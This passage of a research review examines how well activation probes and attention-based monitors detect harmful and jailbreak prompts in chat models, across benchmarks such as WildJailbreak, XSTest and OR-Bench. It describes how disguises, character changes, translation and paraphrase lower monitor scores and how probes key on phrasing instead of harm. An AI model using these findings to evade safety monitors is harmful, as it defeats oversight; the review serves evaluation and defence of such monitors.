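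Results varied even more between individual datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was left out, but only 42.8% of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The best position for reading the activations also depended on the dataset. Moving from the last token of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised the hit rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of emails containing planted instructions.

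The gap may exist because probes detect which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so knowing the dataset is often enough to predict the label.

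Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap, and his evidence on this is mixed. He examined the 50 most heavily weighted features in a probe built on sparse autoencoder features. For 14 of them, leaving out one dataset removed at least half of the feature's weight or reversed its sign, which suggests that the feature's usefulness depended on that dataset. Yet deleting all 14 lowered the pooled AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated. The gap also averaged 12.5 percentage points in mixed datasets, where the dataset's identity doesn't determine the label.

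Another experiment suggests that source and harm are hard to separate inside the model. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, so it seems to have discarded useful information along with the shortcuts. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

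A good score on unseen datasets would rule out some explanations, but not topic reading. Suppose the model has a third cue, S, which is 1 if a prompt comes from a source that contained only harmful prompts in training. A probe that reads only S scores 0.998 on familiar sources and 0.5 on new ones, where S no longer varies with the label. A probe that reads only topic still scores 0.998 on new sources if the harmful prompts are again about weapons and hacking and the harmless ones are again about recipes and homework, because T still switches together with H. Different people and programs wrote the prompts in a new dataset, but its harmful and harmless prompts may still be about the same topics as before.

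Fomin warns that his test understates the gap when the datasets share a methodology. Conversely, a lower score on an unseen dataset doesn't show that a probe is reading topic. The score may fall because the new prompts involve a different kind of attack. A probe that has learned to recognise harmful requests, for example, may have little basis for detecting an instruction planted in a routine email.

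In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) show how the choice of harmless prompts can preserve a topic gap. They tested probes on 13 benchmarks, again leaving out one at a time. Nine contain malicious prompts, and they ranked each of these against one shared pool of harmless prompts. The other four, which are collections of everyday chat and instructions, contribute to that pool.

The shared pool makes results comparable across the nine sets, and an AUROC can be calculated even for a benchmark without harmless prompts. But every malicious set is then compared with much the same everyday requests. For three models, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 on AdvBench, 0.81 to 0.89 on HarmBench and 0.80 to 0.90 on a set of prompt injections. A high AUROC in this design shows that malicious prompts from an unseen source differ from ordinary chat in a way the probe has learned, but that difference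 could be topic.

David and Fomin mainly studied whether adding a short instruction after the user's message makes a probe more accurate. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B by 3.8 percentage points. Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, raised it by 3.6 points. An instruction can therefore improve performance on unseen datasets without mentioning harm.

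Although the AUROCs were similar, the results differed at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Llama, the probe caught about 28 percentage points more of the malicious prompts when the instruction used meaningful labels than when it used "A" and "B", though David and Fomin treat the exact size of this gap as noisy. They also state that they do not claim the probe reads true harmfulness.

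### The strongest case for harm from broad data

Llorente-Saguer's study gives the best evidence of this kind that a probe can follow harm. He tested 12 models from four families, with three versions per family: a base model, a chat model, and a chat model with its refusal direction removed from the weights. He fitted the probes to AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to other collections. The table gives average AUROCs for the probe he optimised for ranking.

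| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, new prompts | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The paper describes these as three held-out harm benchmarks, but AdvBench supplied the training examples, so only HarmBench and JailbreakBench are new sources of harmful prompts. Performance on them was still good in every model, and the lowest AUROC for any model and any pair of collections was 0.941. On the full test set, the AUROCs for chat models with and without their refusal direction differed by at most 0.007, which is evidence that the probe does not merely anticipate a refusal.

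These results suggest the probe is unlikely to be detecting only which dataset a prompt came from, since HarmBench and JailbreakBench have different origins from AdvBench. It is also unlikely to be simply counting alarming words. A word counter would give the XSTest questions high scores because they are full of such words, but the probe ranked them below the harmful prompts almost every time.

The XSTest prompts were even slightly easier to separate from harmful prompts than the Alpaca prompts were. This is odd if harm is the only cue, because harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should be at least as hard to separate as everyday instructions. Part of the explanation may be that XSTest prompts are questions and AdvBench prompts are commands, while Alpaca contains both, so training could have taught the probe that questions tend to be harmless. Prompt length could also contribute,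 because a longer prompt has more chances of producing a large value under maximum pooling.

HarmBench is much easier for the probes here than for David and Fomin's, which were trained on far more data. The two studies used different models, pooling methods and harmless prompts, and David and Fomin trained on a much broader class of attacks. Any of these could account for the difference, so anyone who claims that a probe "generalises to unseen datasets" needs to name the harmful and harmless sets involved.

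Llorente-Saguer's max-pooling and last-token directions were about 73° apart, yet each separated the classes with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 even when he applied it to vectors pooled the other way. He then removed the last-token direction from the activations of four chat models. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for new probes fitted to last-token vectors, but changed by at most 0.02 for those fitted to max-pooled vectors. Ordinary prompts are so easy to separate that very different directions all score well on them, and high scores aren't enough to tell which direction, if any, the model uses.

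Hit rates at 1% false alarms varied much more than the AUROCs, ranging from 71% to 89% across the 12 models for the ranking-optimised probe. Only 750 harmless prompts determine the threshold, so it depends on the seven or eight that score highest, and the confidence intervals are wide. For one Qwen2.5 model, the estimate was 72%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 84%.

AUROC and hit rate diverged most clearly in Gemma-3. When Llorente-Saguer applied the base model's mean-difference direction to the chat version, the AUROC was still 0.922, but the hit rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the chat version.

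The larger gap in the evidence is that the harmful and harmless prompts mostly differ in topic. HarmBench and JailbreakBench cover many of the same subjects as AdvBench, including weapons, fraud and computer intrusion, while Alpaca prompts rarely touch on them. A probe that read only topic would also rank many XSTest questions correctly, because their violent words concern innocent subjects. Schwarz's probes, also trained on ordinary prompts, did much worse when the harmful and harmless requests shared a topic. Llorente-Saguer's study contains no pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, and he lists adversarial wording, long conversations, varied styles and other languages as untested.

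## What disguised harmful and innocent prompts test

Llorente-Saguer's probes scored well on every collection he tried, but most of the harmful prompts in those collections are openly harmful. An adversarial split adds harmful prompts that look innocent and harmless prompts that look harmful, so a probe that relies on appearance gets many of them wrong. Both kinds appear in WildJailbreak, a dataset that Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built for safety training and describe in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*.

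### The four cells of WildJailbreak

Each of the roughly 262,000 prompts in WildJailbreak is either harmful or harmless, and either plain or disguised. This gives four cells:

| Cell | Prompts | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 risk categories |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote harmless requests with alarming words or sensitive subjects |
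| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, rewrote the plain harmful requests |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | The same two models rewrote the plain harmless requests |

The disguises use tactics from real jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful answers past a model's safeguards. Jiang and colleagues collected nearly 17,000 jailbreaks written by chatbot users and used GPT-4 to list the tactics in each. They found about 5,700 distinct tactics, which change a request's style, format, genre or context. A language model then disguised plain requests by rewriting each one with two to seven of the more common tactics. A disguised harmless prompt therefore looks like a jailbreak but asks for nothing harmful. One, for example, asks why left-handed people might face bias at work, using an imaginary scenario and coded terms.

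Jiang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the plain harmful requests, along with requests that a classifier judged harmless. From the disguised harmful prompts, they removed rewrites that had drifted from the original request or no longer carried much risk. Among the disguised harmless prompts, they kept only rewrites that the risk classifier rated as low-risk. This classifier agreed with human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of disguised ones, so wrong labels are probably more common among the disguised prompts.

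The dataset calls its undisguised prompts "vanilla". Many of the harmless ones follow the categories of XSTest, such as a question about exterminating pests in a house, and others ask about a sensitive subject for a good reason, such as how to avoid buying stolen art. A probe trained on the vanilla cells is therefore trained on many harmless prompts with alarming words, while one trained on AdvBench and Alpaca gets few, since Alpaca's prompts are everyday requests. Papers that report training on "plain" prompts need to specify which kind they used.

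Even the plain ("vanilla") harmful and harmless prompts differ in form. The phrase "how can I" occurs 7,466 times in the harmless prompts but at most 415 times in the harmful ones, where "provide me with" is among the most common phrases. A probe could therefore separate many of these prompts by distinguishing questions from demands.

Disguising both classes removes much of this difference, because the new framing dominates the text. "You are a" is the most common three-word phrase in both disguised cells. But some phrases still differ in frequency. "I want you" occurs 9,141 times in the disguised harmful prompts and 3,424 times in the disguised harmless ones, while "imagine you are" occurs 6,668 times in the harmful prompts and 11,588 times in the harmless ones. The gap for "imagine you are" may come from a cleaning step, since Jiang and colleagues describe thinning out prompts with overused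 openings only for the harmful cell.

### What each comparison can show

The four cells allow six pairwise comparisons, and four of them vary a single property by design.

| Comparison | What differs by design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful, plain harmless | Harm | Whether the probe does more than detect alarming words | How it handles disguises |
| Disguised harmful, disguised harmless | Harm | Whether harmful prompts still score higher when both classes look like jailbreaks | Whether topic explains the difference |
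| Plain harmful, disguised harmful | Disguise | Whether a disguise lowers the score of a harmful request | Whether the probe separates harm from innocence |
| Plain harmless, disguised harmless | Disguise | Whether a disguise alone raises the score | Whether the probe catches any harm |
| Disguised harmful, plain harmless | Harm and disguise | Little about harm | Which of the two the probe follows |
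| Plain harmful, disguised harmless | Harm and disguise | Whether harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks outscore open requests for harm | Whether a good score reflects harm or the absence of a disguise |

In the two comparisons where both sets of prompts have the same label, a high AUROC is a bad sign. If a probe responds only to harm, and the disguise leaves the request equally harmful, disguised and plain harmful prompts should score about the same, giving an AUROC near 0.5.

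Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, scored all four cells with one monitor. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attacks on chat models, and tested each goal once in plain form and once inside one of five fixed framings. They used each framing equally often for harmful and harmless goals. Unlike a linear probe on the residual stream, their monitor inserts a short learned marker into the model's input and records how much the final position attends to it. A classifier made of decision trees then turns these readings into a score between 0 and 1.

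AUROC for harmful against harmless goals was 0.936 in plain form and 0.803 inside the framings. These two figures do not show whether the harmful prompts had come to look safer or the harmless ones more dangerous. The average scores in the four cells do. Call the difference between the average harmful and harmless scores the harm gap. Luo and colleagues report that the gap averaged 0.521 over the two forms and was 0.257 smaller with the framings, so

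gap in plain form = 0.521 + 0.257/2 ≈ 0.65

gap with framings = 0.521 − 0.257/2 ≈ 0.39

They also report that adding a framing changed the score by −0.094 on average over the two classes. By the same arithmetic, it lowered the harmful prompts' average score by about 0.22 and raised the harmless prompts' by about 0.03. Nearly all the loss therefore came from lower scores on harmful prompts. With these framings, someone using this monitor would have more reason to worry about missed harmful prompts than about false alarms.

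How much this result shows about topic depends on whether the harmless JailbreakBench goals cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, which would hold topic roughly constant. Luo and colleagues don't report how closely the two lists match.

### Training on plain prompts and testing on disguised ones

To find out what a probe trained on ordinary prompts has learned, a researcher should compare its scores on disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts without retraining it. Detecting the disguise does not help separate the two classes, because both are disguised. The probe also could not have learned accidental differences between them, such as the frequency of "I want you", because its training data contained no disguised prompts.

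Training on the disguised cells answers a different question, namely whether some classifier can separate them. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, trained a six-layer neural network on all four cells, using the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version. The network assigns each prompt to one of the four cells. They tested it on WildJailbreak's disguised test prompts and added 1,000 unseen prompts from each plain cell. Combining the two harmful predictions and the two harmless ones gives this table:

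| Test prompts | Number | Flagged as harmful | Passed as harmless | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% missed |
| Plain harmless | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% false alarms |
| Disguised harmful | 2,000 | 1,837 | 163 | 8% missed |
| Disguised harmless | 210 | 55 | 155 | 26% false alarms |

The classifier makes no errors on the plain prompts, even though many alarming words appear in the harmless ones. All 218 errors are on disguised prompts. The classifier catches 92% of disguised attacks but misses 163, and it flags about a quarter of the harmless prompts written in the same style. A test needs both harmful and harmless disguised prompts to find both kinds of error.

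Combining the cells into one accuracy figure can hide the problem again. A rule that flags every disguised prompt would be right on 2,000 of the 2,210 disguised test prompts, or 90.5%, compared with 90.1% for the trained network. The rule does slightly better only because harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones by almost ten to one.

AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, but pooling easy and hard prompts can inflate it. Saglam and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 over the whole test set. The set's 3,000 harmful and 1,210 harmless prompts form 3.63 million pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Only 420,000 of these pairs, about 12%, consist of two disguised prompts. If all the network's misordered pairs were in that group, its AUROC on disguised prompts alone would be 0.84, and the pooled figure would still be 0.98.

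The safety training experiments by Jiang and colleagues show the same need for both cells. A chat model they fine-tuned on only the harmful cells gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the disguised harmful test prompts, compared with 1.7% for a model fine-tuned on all four cells. But it also refused 54.4% of the disguised harmless prompts, while the model fine-tuned on all four refused 1.6%.

A probe trained on plain prompts can score poorly on disguised ones for reasons other than topic reading. One is that disguised prompts are much longer. Saglam and colleagues report an average of 15 to 19 tokens per prompt in the plain cells and 155 to 186 in the disguised cells. A probe that averages over tokens, or takes the maximum, therefore receives vectors unlike any in its training data.

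The harmful and harmless test prompts supplied with WildJailbreak differ in source and length as well as harm. The harmless ones came from the same process as the training data, and at least three people judged each to be harmless. For the harmful ones, Jiang and colleagues disguised requests from HarmBench instead of GPT-4's plain requests, then kept only attacks that had worked on at least one of several weaker chat models. The harmful test prompts average 142 tokens and the harmless ones 191, whereas in the training data the harmful prompts are longer. If a probe learned from the disguised training cells that longer prompts tend to be harmful, it would perform worse on the test set as a result.

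Keeping only successful attacks may also have made the harmful half harder for probes to detect. Among the 100 disguised harmful prompts that Luo and colleagues tested, the 27 that drew a harmful reply from Llama mostly scored below the other 73, with an AUROC of 0.22. Selecting only successful attacks could therefore remove many of the prompts that are easiest for a monitor to detect.

### When only the harmful prompts have a disguise

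Some tests disguise only the harmful prompts, on the reasoning that attackers use disguises and ordinary users do not. But a classifier can then separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by detecting the disguise, without detecting any harm. Disguises are easy to detect in a model's activations. Saglam and colleagues' network told disguised prompts from plain ones with 99.2% accuracy.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect with three mechanical rules that change the characters of a prompt. They first applied the rules only to harmful prompts, then to both harmful and innocent ones.

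| Prompts changed | AUROC of the monitor | AUROC of a statistic based only on characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.513 |
| Harmful only | 0.85–0.89 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Both classes | 0.50–0.52 | Not reported |

The statistic in the last column uses no language model and does not take the prompts' meaning into account. It was close to guessing on unchanged prompts, but it separated the classes almost perfectly when only the harmful prompts were changed. When both classes were changed, the monitor could no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so its scores of 0.85 to 0.89 with only the harmful prompts changed should not be read as a modest loss of accuracy under attack.

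Changing both the harmful and the innocent prompts can hide topic as well as harm from the model, so a score near 0.5 does not mean that the monitor detects topic. A rewrite that leaves the request readable is therefore more informative than one that obscures the whole text.

Disguising both harmful and innocent prompts removes the presence of the disguise as a cue, but the disguise may still affect the two classes differently, so researchers have to check what it did to each. When Luo and colleagues translated all the prompts into Japanese, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.228, and simpler linear classifiers using the same readings fell to between 0.01 and 0.08. Scores below 0.5 mean that harmful prompts tended to be ranked below innocent ones. The translations resembled one another much more than the English originals did, and Luo and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to this artifact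 rather than counting it as clean evidence that the monitor fails on Japanese.

### From BeaverTails to WildJailbreak

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a monitor trained on another dataset would work on WildJailbreak. They trained it on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset for making models safer, and repeated this with models from five families. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 in cross-validation on other BeaverTails prompts, but between 0.60 and 0.85 on WildJailbreak.

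Llama-3.1-8B, at the top of that range, had an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out BeaverTails prompts and 0.850 on WildJailbreak. Paraphrasing the held-out BeaverTails prompts caused almost the same drop, to 0.858, even though the paraphrases keep each prompt's subject and label and add no deliberate disguise. AUROC was lower still on translations, at 0.802 for Chinese and 0.778 for French. Much of the drop on WildJailbreak could therefore come from a general sensitivity to phrasing rather than from the disguises.

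Performance on the changed prompts also depended on the type of classifier. On held-out BeaverTails prompts, logistic regression and another linear classifier matched the decision trees, with AUROCs near 0.98. Across all the changed test sets, the linear classifiers averaged 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the trees. As with the choice of layer, scores on familiar prompts did not predict which classifier would do better on changed ones. These linear classifiers used attention readings, so probes on the residual stream may score differently.

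The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. Luo and colleagues used 500 safe examples from the original data to choose a threshold that should flag 1% of safe prompts. On WildJailbreak, it flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts and 3% of harmful ones. A threshold chosen on WildJailbreak itself would have flagged 25% of the harmful prompts while flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

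XSTest takes a different approach from WildJailbreak. It doesn't hide harmful requests but keeps alarming words from giving the label away. Its 250 safe prompts come in ten types of 25:

- words with a second, innocent meaning
- figurative language
- safe targets
- safe contexts
- definitions
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups
- real discrimination against nonsensical groups
- historical events
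- the privacy of public figures
- the privacy of fictional characters

Another 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts, which use the same alarming words in requests that a model should refuse.

Tsatsos used this structure to test linear probes. He merged each safe type with its contrasts to form eight groups, then trained on seven and tested on the eighth, repeating this until he had held out every group once. He also chose the layer using only the seven training groups. If the same type appeared in both training and testing, a probe could learn from the training prompts that "kill" is harmless next to "process", then apply this to a similar test question. With whole groups held out, the probe has to classify alarming words in a kind of context that was absent from its training data.

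He trained text-only baselines on the same groups. The best, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an average AUROC of 0.728. A baseline that counted words scored 0.68, and one that used only prompt length scored 0.51. The probes, which he fitted to four base models, scored between 0.878 and 0.931. For every model, they beat the best baseline in every group, with an average margin of 0.15 to 0.20. This is good evidence that the activations provide information that simple word and character counts don't. The exact margins are less certain, because any two rounds of the test share six of their seven training groups.

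Tsatsos then trained each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested it on OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. Its "hard" subset has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's automated moderation classified as safe, and its "toxic" subset has 655 classified as toxic. He added 500 Alpaca instructions to see how often the probes flag everyday requests. The last two columns of the table use the probe's default threshold, a 50% estimated chance that a prompt is unsafe.

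| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest, unseen types | AUROC, OR-Bench toxic against hard | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming innocent prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

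On OR-Bench, the probes beat the text-only baseline by 0.03 to 0.20, though for Llama the two confidence intervals overlapped. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the innocent prompts that sound alarming, but at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to whether a prompt looks harmful.

A probe's AUROC can depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When Tsatsos tested the same probes on the same toxic prompts, but with Alpaca as the harmless set instead of the hard subset, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. If Alpaca had been the only harmless set, the Llama probe would have looked excellent, although its AUROC against alarming innocent prompts was only 0.669.

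Some of the drop on OR-Bench may have other causes. Different people wrote its prompts by a different method, and the text-only baseline lost accuracy too. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the false alarms could be labeling errors. But those errors would have to be very common to account for false-alarm rates of 29% to 42%.

The thresholds also transferred poorly. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. That threshold is stricter than the default, at which the probes flag too many harmless prompts.

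Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models that developers later train from it. He applied each probe unchanged to two of these models, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the mean activations for safe and unsafe prompts had changed direction by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. However, the probes raised more false alarms on the reasoning models at the same threshold, flagging 38% to 68% of the innocent prompts that sound alarming.

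### What one split can hide

These test sets differ in how they make harm hard to recognise, so a probe can do well on one and badly on another. In Tsatsos's results, the Llama probe ranks second of four on XSTest and the Qwen2.5-Math probe ranks last, but they swap places on OR-Bench. A researcher deciding which of these two models to monitor with a probe would choose Llama based on XSTest alone and Qwen2.5-Math based on OR-Bench alone.

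| Split | Harmful half | Harmless half | Failure it can expose | Failure it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Plain requests | Requests with the same alarming words | Flagging prompts for particular words | Missing disguised harm |
| OR-Bench, toxic against hard | Prompts that moderation judged toxic | Prompts that sound harmful | False alarms on sensitive requests | Missing the kinds of disguise in WildJailbreak |
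| WildJailbreak, disguised cells | Requests with jailbreak framings | Harmless requests with similar framings | Missing disguised harm, and flagging the framing itself | Relying on topic |

Many of XSTest's contrasting prompts, like the two "kill" requests, differ in subject, so a probe that follows topic could still rank them correctly. OR-Bench avoids some of this problem because its harmless prompts also touch on sensitive subjects, which may be one reason the probes did worse on it.

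WildJailbreak's disguised cells have a similar weakness. A harmless request about pest control is still about pest control after it is rewritten to look like a jailbreak, while the harmful requests are still about fraud, violence and other risky subjects. Suppose that all the disguised harmful prompts are on alarming topics, but only half of the disguised harmless ones are. The topic reader from the two-cue model would separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones on alarming topics no better than chance, and from the other harmless ones almost perfectly, for an AUROC of about 0.75. This is well above chance and within the range that Luo and colleagues report for WildJailbreak, so a similar score on disguised prompts doesn't show that a monitor detects harm.

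## Evidence that probes follow phrasing and alarming words

A probe can do fairly well on disguised prompts by reading topic, because a disguise rarely changes what a request is about. Researchers can control the cues better by editing prompts. If an edit removes the harm from a request but keeps its sentence structure, a probe that reads harm should stop flagging the request, while one that reads sentence structure should continue. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such edits in *False Sense of Security* to argue that harmfulness probes learn instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harm. The study appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Tsatsos writes that the result counts against using probes for monitoring at all.

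### From one harmful dataset to another

Wang and colleagues tested seven chat models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's last-layer vector at the last token of the prompt. They then fitted a support vector machine (SVM) to these vectors. An SVM is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of either class.

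The harmful prompts came from seven collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions. The harmless ones came from two collections of instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and two of factual questions. Each collection contributed at most 500 prompts.

In the first experiment, each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts, with 20% of the prompts held out for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination of collections. In the second experiment, the probes were trained on Alpaca and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on prompts from collections not used in training. The table gives the range over the seven models.

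| Harmful training prompts | Correct, familiar collections | Correct, Dolly (harmless) | Correct, HarmBench (harmful) | Correct, AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Every prompt in HarmBench and AdvBench is harmful, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful prompts a probe catches. The worst result came from a probe on Gemma-3-27B trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set. It correctly classified 99.4% of prompts similar to its training data but caught none of the HarmBench prompts.

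Other layers and other versions of the models gave similar results. Wang and colleagues compared probes on the first, middle and last layers of three of the models, and also tested the base versions, which have had no safety training. Hit rates on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 47%. Two of the three base models did slightly better than their chat versions, so safety training is unlikely to be the source of the problem. The first layer combines the words of the prompt only once, yet probes on it were right on 94% to 98% of familiar prompts, so fairly shallow cues are evidently enough to pass the usual test.

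### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

These accuracies come from a single threshold, so they could reflect poor ranking or only a shift in the scores. But one threshold still reveals something about the order. Suppose it gives a hit rate h on the harmful prompts and a false-alarm rate f on the harmless ones. Flagged harmful prompts outscore unflagged harmless ones, and unflagged harmful prompts score below flagged harmless ones. The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so

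h(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − h)

For the Gemma-3-27B probe, h is 0 on HarmBench and f is 0.102 on Dolly. The AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly could therefore be anywhere from 0, a complete reversal, to 0.898, a fairly good ranking.

However, a misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation. About a tenth of the Dolly prompts scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so any threshold low enough to flag even one HarmBench prompt would also flag more than 10% of Dolly. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

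Sentence form could produce this pattern. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most Alpaca prompts are commands. A probe trained to separate the two datasets could learn to label questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then miss the harmful commands that make up AdvBench and most of HarmBench, and it would flag some of the ordinary questions in Dolly.

Results from other training sets fit this account. Llorente-Saguer's probes, trained on the commands in AdvBench, separated HarmBench from Alpaca well. Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on 16 varied datasets, caught far more of AdvBench and HarmBench than Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model. David and Fomin also trained on many datasets, and their probes ranked HarmBench prompts much better than chance. These studies differ in layer, position and classifier as well as in training data, so the comparison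 is only suggestive. A direct test would be to rewrite HarmBench's commands as questions and score them with the same probe.

The near-zero hit rates therefore show that a probe trained on one collection of harmful prompts can fail badly on another, but not that every probe will.

### Counting words works too

Wang and colleagues next asked whether a classifier without access to activations could match the probes on familiar prompts. They used Naive Bayes, which learns how much more common each word is in one class than in the other. Its score is

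s(x) = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σⱼ nⱼ(x) · log(P(word j | harmful) / P(word j | harmless))

where nⱼ(x) is the number of times that word j occurs in the prompt. A word that is ten times as common among harmful prompts adds the same amount wherever it stands in the sentence. The classifier can also count pairs or triples of neighbouring words. With single words and pairs, its accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00, and for most combinations of datasets it was above 0.95.

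As with the text-only baselines of Mishra and colleagues, a matching score does not show that a probe uses the same words. Checking that both classifiers make the same decisions would not help much either, because if each is wrong on 2% of prompts, they must agree on at least 96% of them, whatever cues they use. Their cues can be identified only on prompts where the words suggest one label and the meaning suggests another.

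Tsatsos trained probes on prompts of this kind from XSTest. The probes clearly beat the text-only baselines on XSTest, but the margin generally shrank on OR-Bench. He regards this drop as a partial reproduction of the result by Wang and colleagues. His probes could use information that word counts don't capture, and using it helped them fit the XSTest training data. That information helps much less when a probe is trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

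### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

In their central experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o create "cleaned" prompts by replacing the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. In their example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and on Alpaca or Dolly, then used them to score the cleaned prompts, which should be classified as harmless.

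The probes were right on only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts and flagged the rest, though all of these prompts were harmless. These results cover three models, four harmful collections and both harmless ones. On the original test prompts, the probes were right at least 98.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o change the phrasing and sentence structure of the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each probe flagged, calculated from the paper's accuracies, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

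| Model | Source of the prompts | Flagged after cleaning | Flagged after cleaning and paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The prompts in both columns are harmless and, if GPT-4o followed its instructions, ask for the same things. The drop of 58 to 77 percentage points must therefore come from how the requests are written. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts correctly, so the effect is not limited to SVMs.

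At one point the paper states its prediction backwards, saying that a classifier that understands harm should do much worse on cleaned prompts. Such a classifier should do well on them, because the right answer is "harmless". The conclusion that the probes respond to form still follows from the results, but three features of the experiment limit it.

The first is the quality of the cleaned text. GPT-4o had instructions to replace words with innocent ones that sound or look similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Such substitutions can produce text that nobody would write. Activations at the last token may be sensitive to these oddities; *Latent Undertow* (2026) studies how ordinary typos break probes that read this position. The instructions for paraphrasing required text that makes sense and flows naturally, so paraphrasing may have repaired strange wording as well as changing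 the form. The paper describes no human check of either set.

There is also no test of paraphrased harmful prompts, so the recovery has two possible explanations. The probes may judge content correctly once the familiar form is gone, or they may label nearly everything in an unfamiliar form harmless. The low hit rates on unseen collections make the second explanation plausible. In that case, the near-perfect accuracy on paraphrased prompts would not show that the probes are reliable, because an attacker could escape detection by rephrasing a request.

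Finally, these results too are shares of prompts above a threshold. A prompt that starts far above the threshold can lose much of its score and still be flagged. The two-cue model gives an idea of how much this could hide. Let the score be aF + bC plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where F is 1 if a prompt has the form of the harmful training prompts and C is 1 if it has their content. Ordinary harmless prompts then average 0 and harmful ones a + b, with the threshold halfway between. The Llama probe was right on 99.5% of original prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca and flagged 79.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, so

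Φ((a + b)/2) = 0.995, which gives a + b ≈ 5.15

Φ((a − b)/2) = 0.794, which gives a − b ≈ 1.64

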